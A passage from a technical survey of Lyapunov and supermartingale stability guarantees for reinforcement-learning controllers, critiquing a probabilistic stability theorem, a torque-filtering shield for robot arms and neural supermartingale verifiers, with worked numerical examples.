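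The 2020 theorem refers to infinitely long trajectories. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to replace them with M independent trajectories of T steps. The cost is now c(s) = min(‖s‖², c̄), the squared distance from the target with an upper limit c̄. For each recorded step they calculate

ΔL = L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c(s).

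The theorem keeps the earlier assumptions and adds one about how fast the distribution of states approaches its long-run limit. The distance between the distribution and its limit at each step, summed over T steps, must be at most 2T^κ for some κ between 0 and 1.

**Theorem.** Let b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄. If the average ΔL over all recorded steps is at most −ε, and T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−κ)), then the expected squared distance from the target goes to zero with probability at least

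1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁T^(κ−1))/b₂)²).

The term 2b₁T^(κ−1) accounts for the trajectories' finite length. The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of M independent, bounded quantities differs from its expected value by more than a given amount, so more trajectories give more confidence.

However, no data can meet both conditions of the theorem as printed, so it never applies. During a trajectory, L can fall by at most its starting value, which is at most α₂c̄. The average ΔL is therefore never below −α₂c̄/T, so it can reach −ε only if T is at most α₂c̄/ε. The second condition requires T to be at least (α₂ + α₃)c̄/ε, which is always larger. As in 2020, the cause is that the long-run average being estimated cannot be negative.

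The experiment's settings show how large the conflict is. With α₃ = 0.005, ε = 0.0001, c̄ = 1,000 and α₂ at its smallest possible value of 0.01, the theorem requires trajectories of at least 150,000 steps, but the experiment used 250. Over 150,000 steps, L could fall by at most 0.00007 per step on average, less than the required 0.0001.

The learning algorithm doesn't depend on the theorem. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, makes actions more likely if low costs follow them. L-REINFORCE adds the value of L at the final state to those costs, so ending in a bad state counts against the actions that led there. The only test used a simulated cart-pole with three possible forces and 20 trajectories per update. L-REINFORCE balanced the pole and held the cart in position from several starting points, while under REINFORCE the cart failed to settle and the pole kept swinging. One task and one old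 baseline are weak evidence, but the extra term is a sensible way to account for costs after the trajectory ends.

### Checking descent while the machine runs

A controller can also enforce descent at the current state without proving it everywhere in advance. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) do this for robot arms in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*. A conventional adaptive controller drives the arm, and a policy trained with SAC adds a correction to its torques. Before the torques τ reach the motors, a filter called a shield tests whether

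V̇ + αV ≤ 0,

where V is a learned function of the form xᵀP(x)x and α is the required rate of descent.

An arm's acceleration depends linearly on the torques, so V̇ = a + bᵀτ, where a and b depend only on the state. If the left-hand side of the test exceeds zero by e, the shield subtracts (e/‖b‖²)b from τ. Like Chow and colleagues' action projection, this is the smallest change that makes the action pass the test. For a single joint with b = 0.5 and e = 1, the shield lowers the torque by 2.

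If the shield always works, V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt), so the state converges exponentially. This guarantee has several conditions:

- The arm stays inside the region for which the designer has bounded the relevant quantities.
- The motors can deliver whatever torque the shield requests.
- Wherever b is zero, and the torques therefore cannot influence V, V already falls at the required rate.
- The model used to calculate a and b is correct, or the shield subtracts a margin for its error.

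The method is not model-free, because the designer must know the arm's inertia matrix to calculate b. A neural network learns only the forces that the standard equations omit, such as complicated friction. As in Zhou and colleagues' method, the margin is the largest model error times the steepest slope of V. With the paper's cautious bound of 600 on the slope, an error of only 0.01 requires a margin of 6. The margin also depends on the largest error, but training measures the average error.

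The proof doesn't fit the tracking experiments either. The state x includes both the joint angles and their distance from the reference, and V reaches zero only if both do. Even an arm that follows a moving reference perfectly has non-zero angles, so V cannot keep shrinking and the test must eventually become impossible to pass.

In simulations of a two-joint arm following a sine wave, the results depended heavily on the payload. With 0.4 kg and normal friction, the learned system's tracking error was 0.194 radians, compared with 0.416 for the adaptive controller alone. At the other seven payloads, the adaptive controller alone did better. With no payload, the learned system's error was 22 radians, about three and a half full turns. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this partly to states where b is almost zero. With b = 0.01 and e = 1, the shield would change the torque by 100.

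In a separate test at 0.4 kg, the error was 0.397 without the shield, 0.247 with it and 0.443 with a margin for model error added. The lowest error came from the shield without the margin, whose guarantee assumes a perfect model. On a simulated seven-joint arm, the method roughly matched a controller that used the exact equations, with an error of 0.165 against 0.162, and the shield intervened in 36 percent of steps.

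### Supermartingales for random disturbances

When random disturbances act on a system, V may rise by chance even under a good controller. The usual remedy is to require V to be a supermartingale, as Chow and colleagues' L was:

E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x).

This condition averages over the disturbance at each state and must hold at every state separately. LAC's condition also averages over states, so the Lyapunov function can rise at some states if it falls enough at others.

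To show that the system arrives somewhere, the expected value has to fall by a fixed amount. A ranking supermartingale is a non-negative function with

E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state outside a target region, for some ε > 0. The system then reaches the region with probability one, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. This is the random counterpart of Perkins and Barto's first theorem.

For example, suppose the opening system also receives a random disturbance at each step, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. With V = x², the disturbance raises the expected next value of V by 0.0033. The target region is |x| ≤ 0.25. When |x| is between 0.25 and 0.5, V still falls by at least 0.039 per step on average, so from 0.5 the system takes at most 6.4 steps on average to reach the target region. Once inside, it cannot leave, because even the worst disturbance moves it from 0.25 only to about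 0.241.

In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2022), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained networks to satisfy this condition for fixed policies. Their program alternates between a learner, which reduces a loss that penalizes grid states where the expected value does not fall enough, and a verifier. The verifier checks the condition at each grid state, with a margin to cover the states in between, much as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for systems without noise. States that fail the check go back into training.

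The verifier also needs the expected value of a neural network at a random next state. This has no simple formula, so the verifier divides the possible disturbances into small cells, finds an upper bound on V over each cell by interval arithmetic, and weights the bounds by the cells' probabilities. In the one-dimensional example, ten cells would each cover a range of 0.02 and have a probability of 0.1. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of disturbances, in addition to the growth of the grid.

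Lechner and colleagues assume that the system cannot leave the target region once it enters. In 2023, Ansaripour and colleagues removed this assumption in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* by using a stricter kind of supermartingale that also limits how often the system can leave.

Both methods require the equations of motion and the probabilities of the disturbances. Without them, a learner would have to return the machine to each state on the grid many times to estimate the expected value there.
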